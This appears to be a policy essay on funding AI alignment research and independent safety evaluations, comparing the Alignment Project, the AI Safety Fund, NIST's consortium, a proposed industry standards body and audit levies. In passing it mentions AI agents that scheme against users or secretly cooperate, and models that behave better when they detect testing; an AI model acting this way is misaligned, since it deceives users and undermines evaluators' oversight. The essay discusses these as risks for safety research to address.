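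In February 2026 UK AISI announced 60 winners from more than 800 applications, which came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It also announced another £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. OpenAI, Microsoft and four other partners joined at the same time, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total, but the companies' combined share is probably higher. If the total includes all of AWS's credits, OpenAI and AWS together account for 39%, before counting anything from Anthropic or Microsoft.

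The research agenda comes from UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, which sets two broad goals. One is to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, and the other is to build systems that don't try. The winners include mathematicians, cognitive scientists and economists. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describe how it chose them:

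1. "Research sponsors" from UK AISI judged short proposals on their relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, and on whether the team could deliver.
2. Each shortlisted team spent a few weeks improving its proposal with a sponsor.
3. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full proposals. Each funder could also score them by its own criteria.
4. A selection board made the final decisions.

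The separate panel is a sensible precaution, but it saw only the 101 shortlisted proposals. The sponsors made roughly 700 of the 740 rejections before that stage.

The funders' right to use their own criteria could matter more. The Alignment Project is both a fund and a list of approved proposals that partners can pick from. For example, according to Amii (2026), two researchers at the Canadian institute received their Alignment Project money through Canada's own research programme. A developer could in principle pay only for the approved projects it liked.

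OpenAI said that its money would only increase the number of projects funded and would not affect which ones were chosen, according to Particle News' *OpenAI and Microsoft back UK Alignment Project*. The dates partly support this. Applications closed in September 2025, five months before OpenAI's contribution became public, so applicants had little reason to write proposals that would please OpenAI. Applicants to a later round, however, would know who the funders were.

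Seven outside advisers "guide the direction and research focus" of the project, according to UK AISI. Two have ties to developers. Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which is not among the project's listed backers. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, also sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted in July 2025. When OpenAI joined the project, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* listed only Kolter's university post.

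A third adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the 60 grants. None of this shows that an adviser influenced a grant, and UK AISI's rules require it to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage. Still, UK AISI could easily publish each adviser's ties and say which decisions that person stayed out of.

### The second round that did not open

The government promised in February 2026 to open a second round that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reported that applications were closed and that the institute was "unlikely" to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. The new partners made the first round larger, but there has not yet been a second.

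Staff departures may be part of the reason. Members of the team that ran the project, including UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, left to start Resolution, a nonprofit that aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving is more than four times the Alignment Project's total. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs.

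Money is probably not the obstacle. In October 2026 the government promised UK AISI an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A quarter of that would pay for another round as large as the first without any developer's help. Developers are also willing to contribute more when they can do so in kind. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory, twice what the government is investing, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026).

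### How the AI Safety Fund lost its outside administrator

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with four philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. It has a little over $10 million and no government partner. The companies chose the Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, to run it.

Meridian invited its first grantees to apply instead of holding an open competition. It promised to make the grantees' results public but would pay only for research on models that companies had already released, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Early grants produced two tests of whether AI models could help someone misuse biology. The nonprofit SecureBio wrote 322 questions about laboratory work with viruses, and Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts about bacteria.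 In June 2025, the bacteria prompts were still awaiting a check on whether publishing them would be dangerous, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

That same month, Meridian announced it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, which the same four companies had founded, took over the fund. In December 2025 it named a new group of 11 grantees, chosen from more than 100 proposals, that had received over $5 million in total. They include FAR.AI and Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users. SecureBio and Nemesys Insights won grants again. Most of the new projects measure dangers rather than try to make models better aligned.

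The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says the forum plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that address "urgent bottlenecks". If the fund raised little more than $10 million, the first round, running costs and all future grants have to come out of less than $5 million.

Someone who wants to study an embarrassing weakness in one of these companies' models must now apply to an organisation that the company helped to found. The companies could have avoided this by naming an independent successor to Meridian when they set up the fund. They did not force Meridian out, though, and nothing suggests that the forum has favoured research friendly to them.

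### Google DeepMind's call for multi-agent research

Google DeepMind announced the third fund in June 2026 with Schmidt Sciences, the charity Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Google's charitable arm also supports it. The partners offer up to $10 million for research on how AI agents from different organisations interact, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). Agents that are safe individually might, for example, secretly cooperate or spread an attack from one company's system to another's.

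Awards can reach $1 million each, so the money would cover ten awards of that size. Applications closed in August, and the partners planned to announce the winners in autumn 2026.

To test additionality, the selection criteria require applicants to show why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem without help, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. The Alignment Project's five criteria include no such test, although a smaller UK AISI scheme, the Challenge Fund, asked for research that would not otherwise happen.

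The funders have more control here than in the Alignment Project. They consider applications jointly, and whoever pays for a project may attach conditions to it. Their own work also shaped the agenda, which draws on papers from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. Research on failures that arise when several companies' agents interact is important, but it is less likely to embarrass any one developer than a close study of that developer's newest model.

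### How the three funds compare

The table scores each fund on the five safeguards from the comparison of the Health Effects Institute with the tobacco and alcohol projects.

| Safeguard | Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund | Multi-agent call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced payers | Good: governments, philanthropies and several companies | Partial: four developers and four donors, but no government | Partial: a public agency and two nonprofits, but only one developer |
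| Multi-year money | Weak: projects of up to two years and no second round so far | Weak: the fund is spending what remains | Weak: projects of up to two years, usually renewed one year at a time |
| Independent selection | Partial: a separate panel, but funders may use their own criteria | Partial under Meridian, weak since the forum took over | Weak: the funders choose |
| Separate review | Weak: the project's own team checks final reports | Weak: no published procedure for judging finished work | Weak: yearly progress checks by Schmidt Sciences |
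| Duty to publish | Weak: publication limits vary with the funder and project | Partial: the first round promised public results | Weak: none in the call's guidelines |

The Alignment Project does best because it has the widest mix of funders and the staff who help applicants don't make the final assessment. Its weakest points would be cheap to fix. Spending the same share of its budget on scientific review as the Health Effects Institute does, less than 3%, would cost at most about £0.8 million, which is less than two average grants.

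A formal duty to publish is useful even for academic grantees, who will publish many of their results anyway, because they may never write up a negative result unless the grant requires it. If a promising method for catching deceptive models turns out not to work, other teams need to know.

### What $50 million a year could look like

Suppose a government and five developers want to fund $50 million of alignment research a year, somewhat more than the Alignment Project's first round. They could spend $40 million on about 65 grants of the same average size as in that round, $5 million on computing from any supplier, $3 million on selecting projects and reviewing and publishing finished work, and $2 million on administration. The table shows three ways to raise the money.

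| | Government-run fund | Endowed institute | Levy on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Government $20 million a year, developers $4 million each, philanthropies $10 million | Developers, about $82 million each, once | Developers, 0.05% of $100 billion in combined AI sales |
| Developers' share | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| When a developer can stop paying | When its pledge ends | It has already paid | Only if the law changes |
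| Who controls the choice of grants | A committee that the government appoints | The institute's own board | A body named in the law |
| What it takes to start | A ministry and willing partners | An agreement among developers | Legislation |

**A government-run fund** would be the quickest to start, since UK AISI has already built the application system. The main objection is that governments change their plans and lose staff. The missing second round is a mild example. A more severe one is Natcast, the American chip research centre that lost $7.4 billion in funding.

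The partners could reduce this risk by paying five years of contributions into a separate account and having the legislature authorise the operator by name. That would protect the money, though it could not stop a good team from leaving. The government would also still share the companies' interest in AI adoption. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project, it argued that solving alignment would remove "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption". A ministry that wants people to use AI may prefer research that reassures them.

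**An endowed institute** would get all its money at the start. If its investments earned 4% above inflation, it would need $1.25 billion, or $250 million from each developer, to spend $50 million a year forever. If it planned to close after ten years, about $410 million would be enough. The institute should not hold the money in developers' shares, because bad news about their models that lowered the share price would also shrink the endowment.

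Once the developers had paid, they could not threaten to withdraw, so it would matter less that they were the only funders. But they would have chosen the people in charge, and nobody could easily correct a bad choice. As Wallsten argues about research bodies in general, founders' decisions last long after the founders step back.

The developers could address this by letting national science academies appoint the board, with a public evaluation after five years that could lead to the board's replacement. Limiting the institute to ten years would also reduce the damage if it failed to adapt to changes in the field.

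Resolution shows that a new alignment organisation can raise money on this scale, although its only funder so far is a philanthropy. It could not easily take on the institute's job too. It has a small budget for grants to others, but it mainly does its own research, so if it handed out most of the field's money it would be judging proposals from its competitors.

**A levy on developers** deals best with free-riding because no company can refuse to pay. If the levy were 0.05% of AI sales, a developer with $40 billion in sales would owe $20 million a year and one with $2 billion would owe $1 million. A levy doesn't need the minimum and maximum payments that SEMATECH set for its dues, which kept small firms out and favoured large ones.

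Britain made a similar change for gambling in April 2025. Gambling companies used to decide how much to donate to research, prevention and treatment. They now pay a compulsory levy, and a fifth of the proceeds goes to research.

A national levy could reach developers abroad if the government charged it on all sales to customers in its own country. If those customers accounted for a fifth of the $100 billion, the rate would have to be 0.25% to raise the same amount. The levy would still miss models that people download for free, and developers would lobby to lower it.

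Companies might also cut their own safety work by the amount they pay, as SEMATECH's members may have cut their own research. A levy should at least not let companies deduct safety spending from what they owe, because they could then relabel ordinary engineering as safety work.

A levy looks like the best way to raise the money, and an independent institute looks like the best way to spend it. A single law could create both. Without such a law, the ten-year endowment would be the safest place for developers' money, provided the developers gave up control of its board. A government-run fund is a reasonable stopgap, and would be a much better one if it adopted the review and publication rules that the Alignment Project lacks.

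### Research that needs a developer's permission

None of these designs would automatically give researchers access to unreleased models. Even UK AISI, which tests such models, has no legal power to demand access and depends on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

Alignment research needs this access less often than safety evaluations do. One of the Alignment Project's grants pays economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere to study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Other teams can experiment on models that anyone can download. The fund could reserve $25 million of its $40 million in grants for such work, so that nearly two-thirds would continue if every developer stopped cooperating.

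Someone eventually has to check whether a method that works on a small public model also works on the most capable ones. Researchers could send their code to a developer, which would run it on an unreleased model while an independent observer recorded the result. The developer could then keep the model private without asking the researchers to trust its own summary of the result. Both sides should agree on the exact version of the model beforehand, because otherwise the developer could try several and report the most flattering result.

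### When developers hire the grantees

Developers need the same people as the fund and can usually pay them more. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, a machine-written page, reports that more than 40% of Anthropic's research fellows go on to full-time jobs. The figure is rough and comes from a company programme, and it would probably be lower for university researchers with independent grants.

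A grantee who joins a developer may do useful safety work there, so the move is not necessarily a loss. The greater worry is that a researcher who hopes for a job at a developer may soften a finding about it, and a fund can't easily detect that.

A lead researcher's departure can also end a project. The Alignment Project signs its agreements with universities, and an agreement ends if the lead applicant moves to another university. If a fund treated a move to a company the same way, a developer could stop an unwelcome study by hiring its lead researcher, even without meaning to. Each grant should therefore name a second researcher who can finish the work, and require the team to publish what it has if nobody can.

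Banning grantees from taking jobs with developers would go too far, because the field is short of people and many good researchers would not apply. Grantees could instead disclose any job talks with a company whose models they study. The few people who award the grants could accept a stricter rule, such as a two-year wait before working for a developer.

### Alignment research that improves the product

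Some alignment research has been very profitable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as alignment research and later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

One of the Alignment Project's grants could have a similar double use. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a way to make training AI models more predictable, which might make the models easier to steer towards safe behaviour. They will also test whether a related change speeds up training and improves performance, which developers would want regardless of their interest in safety.

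Refusing to fund any work that could be profitable would exclude some of the most useful alignment methods, since developers adopt profitable ones fastest. The multi-agent call has a better test, which is whether companies are likely to solve the problem without help. A speculative project can pass even if it might improve products one day, because companies often won't pay for research that uncertain. A project should normally fail the test if a developer already has a team working on the same method.

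The fund also needs to keep one developer from buying exclusive rights to a method that would make every model safer. The Alignment Project lets grantees own their inventions but takes a free, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. If a university later sold the rights to one company, UK AISI could still offer the method to that company's rivals. The terms may differ for start-ups that take money from private investors, who might also want to keep results secret. A fund that wants its methods to spread should therefore pay for them with grants and let investors finance the products built on them.

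## Which structure could run shared safety evaluations?

Safety evaluations depend more on access to unreleased models than alignment research does, and a result can cost the developer far more than the test. Suppose a new model would bring in $6 billion a year. An evaluation might cost $2 million, but a finding that delays the model's release by four weeks would cost about $460 million in sales. The developer therefore has much more reason to care who runs the evaluation than what it costs.

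Rival developers also gain less from sharing test results than from sharing research. Every developer can use a new alignment method, but one company's passing score doesn't help the others, and its failing score may help them by delaying a competitor. Developers have a common interest in good tests and may want a trusted tester, but they don't share an interest in the results.

### A consortium that does not test products

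The United States already has a large AI consortium, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. It had more than 200 members at its launch in early 2024, and each paid $1,000 a year, according to VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium*. Membership later passed 280. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* lists Microsoft, Google and OpenAI as members, along with nonprofits and state and local governments.

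The fee would raise $280,000 a year if all 280 members paid it, about a third of what Wallsten's proposed institute would spend on one scholar. Members mainly contribute expertise, data, products and models under a research agreement with NIST. Their original task was to help write guidelines on subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities, attacking models to find their weaknesses, and watermarking AI-generated content.

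The US AI Safety Institute got access to unreleased models through separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, signed in August 2024, rather than through the consortium. It would have been hard to keep an unreleased model confidential among more than 200 organisations, many of them competitors. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart jointly published evaluations of a model from each company.

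The change of government affected the consortium's purpose more than its membership. In March 2025 Wired reported that new instructions to members no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness and included a request to reduce "ideological bias". In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and told it to focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI. Existing members had to sign an amended agreement. NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests little had been happening.

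Some safety work survived in the six new task groups. One restarts earlier work on chemical and biological security, and another is looking for gaps in the science of AI evaluation. A third will write "zero drafts", early versions of testing standards that private standards bodies can develop. A fourth will work with the intelligence agencies' research arm to study leaks of sensitive information and models' vulnerability to attack.

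The amended agreement also limits what members may say publicly about the consortium. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, they may use one approved paragraph and reshare NIST's announcements, and they must send NIST any opinion article for clearance. NIST can reasonably stop companies from advertising membership as a government endorsement, but these rules would also make it hard for a member to publicly criticize the consortium.

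The approved paragraph includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". The consortium can therefore help design a test, but someone else has to run it on a developer's model. NIST has begun to do some evaluation outside the consortium. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that a new programme would measure models' performance in selected areas using exclusive data, which should be harder for developers to train on.

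### The government's own testers

The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and is now CAISSI, the small centre that stopped publishing its evaluations in 2026. It still tests advanced models and has a role in the administration's framework for testing them before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

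That voluntary framework rests on an executive order from June 2026, which covers models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that national security agencies build a classified test, and a model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer to provide up to 30 days of access to the model before first releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

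The director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it. The federation objects that nobody outside can catch a mistake, and it proposes that federally funded research centres also serve as independent assessors. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money, and one of them, MITRE, already runs the airlines' safety database. Outsiders can't judge the rest of the framework either, because the White House had not published it a month after finalising it in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

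CAISI has had trouble keeping a leader. The government hired and dismissed one director within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months, ABC News reported. The head of NIST has been filling in. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where AI decisions are made. Some observers think the move could bring the centre more influence and money, though critics worry about its independence.

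### The companies' plan for a Standards Authority

Meanwhile, the largest developers have been planning a body of their own. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for brokerage firms. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

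The companies had wanted federal oversight. A draft executive order would have provided it, but the draft didn't win enough support within the administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies then decided to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The group's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

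At that stage the authority was still a plan. A working group had discussed well-known people who might run it, but the companies had not set out its enforcement powers. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cites later reports that it would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. This role is more modest than the one Hassabis proposed, because a body that certifies auditors need not test models itself.

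Hassabis argues that most of the money has to come from industry, because large-scale testing needs expensive computing and staff whom developers also want to hire. CAISSI can't compete for many of them on its small budget. Accounting offers a precedent, with private bodies writing the standards and a regulator overseeing them. In *Financial Assurance*, the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, judged that arrangement relatively effective, though not beyond criticism.

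The sharpest objection came from a competitor, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, who accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the largest companies deciding who writes them. A testing standard that costs $20 million to meet would be a minor expense for Google but could keep a start-up out of the market. Gomez has a commercial interest in making this argument, but it holds regardless. Bill Gates argued more generally that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

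### What FINRA has that the plan lacks

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and spends over $1 billion a year, nearly all of it from the industry. Firms pay according to their income, staff numbers and trading, with further charges for services such as registering brokers. The Standards Authority is modeled on FINRA and shares its reliance on industry funding, so the important differences between them are in the law behind FINRA.

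| | FINRA | Standards Authority plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that trade securities for the public | No legal requirement |
| Board | More public members than industry members, with industry seats for small, medium and large firms | Not announced |
| Rules | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most changes | No government approval |
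| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and bans from the industry | Not announced |
| Appeals | To the SEC and then to federal courts | Not announced |
| Who checks the body itself | The SEC, which can inspect it and remove its officers | No government overseer |

An AI developer that disliked the Standards Authority's findings could leave and lose only some goodwill, unless customers or insurers insisted on the Authority's approval. A brokerage firm can't leave FINRA and keep trading with the public. The nuclear industry's inspectorate relies on voluntary cooperation, as the Authority would, but a government regulator backs it.

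Federal oversight protects the firms as well as the public, because courts have largely exempted rules that the SEC supervises from competition law. An unsupervised group of developers that delayed a rival's model would face the same antitrust problems as a private pause. The law also limits how much power a private body can have. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision. If a later law gave the Standards Authority power to keep a model off the market, that power would probably need a similar government review.

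Oversight by both FINRA and the SEC is better than oversight by one alone, but both can miss the same fraud. FINRA's own review in 2009 found that it had missed chances to investigate Allen Stanford, whose fraud cost investors about $7 billion. The SEC had also failed to stop him for years.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in India provides unusually good evidence on who should pay an inspector. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a reform with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state.

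Plants there with a high potential to pollute had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the limit for particles, but independent engineers who measured the same chimneys found that 59% did.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

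1. The plant no longer chose its auditor, who was assigned at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
3. Engineers from independent technical colleges repeated a sample of the readings, about one in five, soon after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at plants in the new system than at plants that had hired them, so the reform did not work only by replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

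The plants also cut their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations across all the pollutants measured, compared with the control group. If emissions followed a bell curve, a drop of this size would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The worst polluters accounted for most of the improvement, probably because the regulator reserved its severe penalties for them. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

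More inspections do not necessarily reduce pollution. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same economists, describes a related experiment in which the regulator roughly doubled its own inspections at a random half of 960 plants. Average emissions did not fall significantly. The extra visits mostly went to plants that were not extreme polluters, which the regulator was unlikely to punish anyway.

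There is a strong case for copying the audit reform in AI, but there are also reasons to expect a weaker result. The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. The regulator could also shut down a plant, while no American agency has a comparable general power over AI models. Finally, it is harder to check whether a model can help with a cyberattack than whether a plant meets a particle limit, because two competent AI teams may get different answers if one tries harder or writes better prompts.

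Unlike factory chimneys, some AI models behave better when they detect that they are being tested, so even an honest evaluator with no conflict of interest can get a reassuring result that is wrong. A developer can also refuse to hand over its model, whereas the Gujarat auditors had a legal reason to be at the plant.

### What METR could see

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, published an outside review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is that Anthropic was right.

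METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves some credit for showing METR this unflattering material and accepting a critical review, which it had no general legal duty to do. But another developer could refuse, or Anthropic could share less next time.

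METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits from them. It therefore avoids the main problem with the Gujarat auditors, who were paid by the firms they audited. But it still depends on developers' goodwill for access to their next models.

### A dispute over talking to an evaluator

An outside reviewer can learn only part of what matters from documents, so conversations with a developer's staff matter too. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported that the two sides disagree about why (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

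OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

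Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, since neither side has published the communications. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, including security measures that would help an attacker, and it can't let each employee decide what to share. But whatever the facts of the case, other employees will probably be more careful with evaluators from now on. A researcher who knows that a test was too easy may not mention it unless asked, and the evaluator may not know to ask.

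A shared evaluation scheme could settle much of this by contract. Before testing began, the developer and the evaluator would agree on which topics staff could discuss freely and which needed approval, and the developer would promise not to punish staff who kept to those limits. A company lawyer could keep a record of the conversations, but should not sit in on all of them. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report serious risks internally or to the authorities. It does not appear to protect routine conversations with a private evaluator, so the contract would need to protect them.

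### AVERI's audits and the Illinois law

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to work out what a proper audit of a developer would involve. AVERI designs and promotes audits but does not plan to conduct them. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole company and not just its models. This includes its security, how it uses models internally before release, and whether it follows its own safety policies.

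Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely on much of what the company tells them. The fourth involves continuous checks that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. Reaching the higher levels is still largely a research problem.

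The levels would make it harder to pass off a quick check as a thorough one. Currently, a developer can announce that outside experts tested its model, whether they had three days with a public version or three months with full access. An insurer or a large customer could use a published level to see how thorough the test was.

Illinois will soon create a market for such work. A law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If developers comply by hiring their own auditors, the arrangement could closely resemble Gujarat's before the experiment. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) records earlier warnings from people who commented on federal AI policy that auditors can become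 captured by the companies that hire them.

### Three ways to organise the testing

Two published proposals would break the link between developers and their auditors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that frontier developers pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate between companies and have a protected channel for reporting interference. The paper cites the AI Safety Fund as a precedent for independent management, but that fund was losing its outside administrator at about the time the paper was written.

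The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) gives the government a larger role. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opted in, and assign the audits. The federation prefers this to having officials do all the testing because recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so its leaders could come under the same political pressure. And because participation would be voluntary, the scheme would not cover developers that declined to join, which may be the ones most in need of an audit.

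The table compares a pooled fund of this kind with two alternatives.

| | Auditor hired by the developer | Pooled fund with assigned evaluators | Public laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer | The fund, by lottery among qualified teams | The government |
| Who pays | The developer | All developers together | Taxpayers |
| Why a finding might be softened | The auditor wants another contract | Developers threaten to leave the fund | Officials want to protect an industry or a policy |
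| Main strength | Can start at once | No evaluator depends on pleasing one client | Can use classified information |
| How it gets the model | By contract | As a condition of membership | By agreement, unless a law requires access |

Hiring an auditor directly is still better than no outside test, particularly if the contract guarantees publication. It is also the only option a developer can adopt without waiting for anyone else.

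The UK's AI Security Institute, which has three years' experience of testing frontier models, is the strongest example of a public laboratory. But its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute wants to work with developers on practices that could later become formal standards, and is not seeking to impose requirements on them. That probably helps it keep their cooperation, but it also means that a developer can ignore its advice.

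### A levy on five unequal developers

A levy of 0.05% of AI sales, like the one for alignment research, could pay for evaluations. Suppose five developers with combined sales of $100 billion a year release 20 models that need testing, and a fund needs $50 million a year to test them. The table, in millions of dollars, compares the levy with two other ways to divide the bill.

| Developer | AI sales | Models tested | Levy of 0.05% of sales | Equal shares | Fee of $2.5 million per model |
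|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 12.5 |
| B | 30,000 | 4 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 20,000 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 8,000 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| E | 2,000 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Total | 100,000 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Equal shares would take 0.5% of E's sales and only 0.025% of A's, which would support Gomez's complaint about a cartel. A fee per model seems fairer, since testing a small company's model can cost as much as testing a large one's. But it gives every developer a reason to submit fewer models, perhaps by describing a new one as a minor update. Under the levy, an extra test costs the developer nothing, so the fund would have to decide which models to test first.

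Koivula and Tlaie would set contributions at 0.05% of capital spending, which they estimated at $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies. That favours developers that rent their computing. If one company spends $60 billion on its own data centres and a similar rival rents nearly everything and invests only $2 billion, the first pays $30 million and the second $1 million. Sales or total spending on computing, whether owned or rented, would be a better basis.

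The levy's weakness is that it depends on A, which pays 40% of the total. If membership were voluntary and A left after a bad result, the other four would have to pay 0.083% of their sales instead of 0.05% to keep the budget the same. The fund would also lose access to the largest developer's models. A law could make contributions compulsory, as it does for brokers. Without one, each developer could pay three years of contributions in advance and forfeit the money if it left. In either case, votes should not be proportional to contributions.

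The fund might spend $35 million on the 20 evaluations, at $1.75 million each. Following the Gujarat example, a second team would repeat four of them, chosen at random after the first team had reported, for another $7 million. The remaining $8 million would pay for new tests, secure computers and administration. These prices are invented, and a thorough evaluation of a very capable model could cost much more.

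Random assignment would need some adjustment because few teams can do this work. If the fund had accredited eight teams and three had recently worked for developer A, it could draw one of the other five for A's next model. Tests for biological weapons risks would need a separate draw among teams with the right expertise. Learning a developer's systems takes time, so a team might keep the same developer for two or three models and then have to switch to another.

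A combination of the pooled fund and the public laboratory looks best. The fund would assign most of the evaluations, and the laboratory would do the repeat tests and any that needed classified information. The laboratory's budget would not depend on the fund, and a government would find it harder to suppress a finding that a private team had already recorded. Both would publish their results on the same fixed schedule.

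The fund would also need someone outside it to act on the results, as the regulator could in Gujarat. Illinois could partly meet this need by accepting only audits from evaluators assigned by a neutral body, which would give even a reluctant developer a reason to join the fund. The first audits are due in 2028, which leaves about a year to accredit the evaluators and agree on what they may see.
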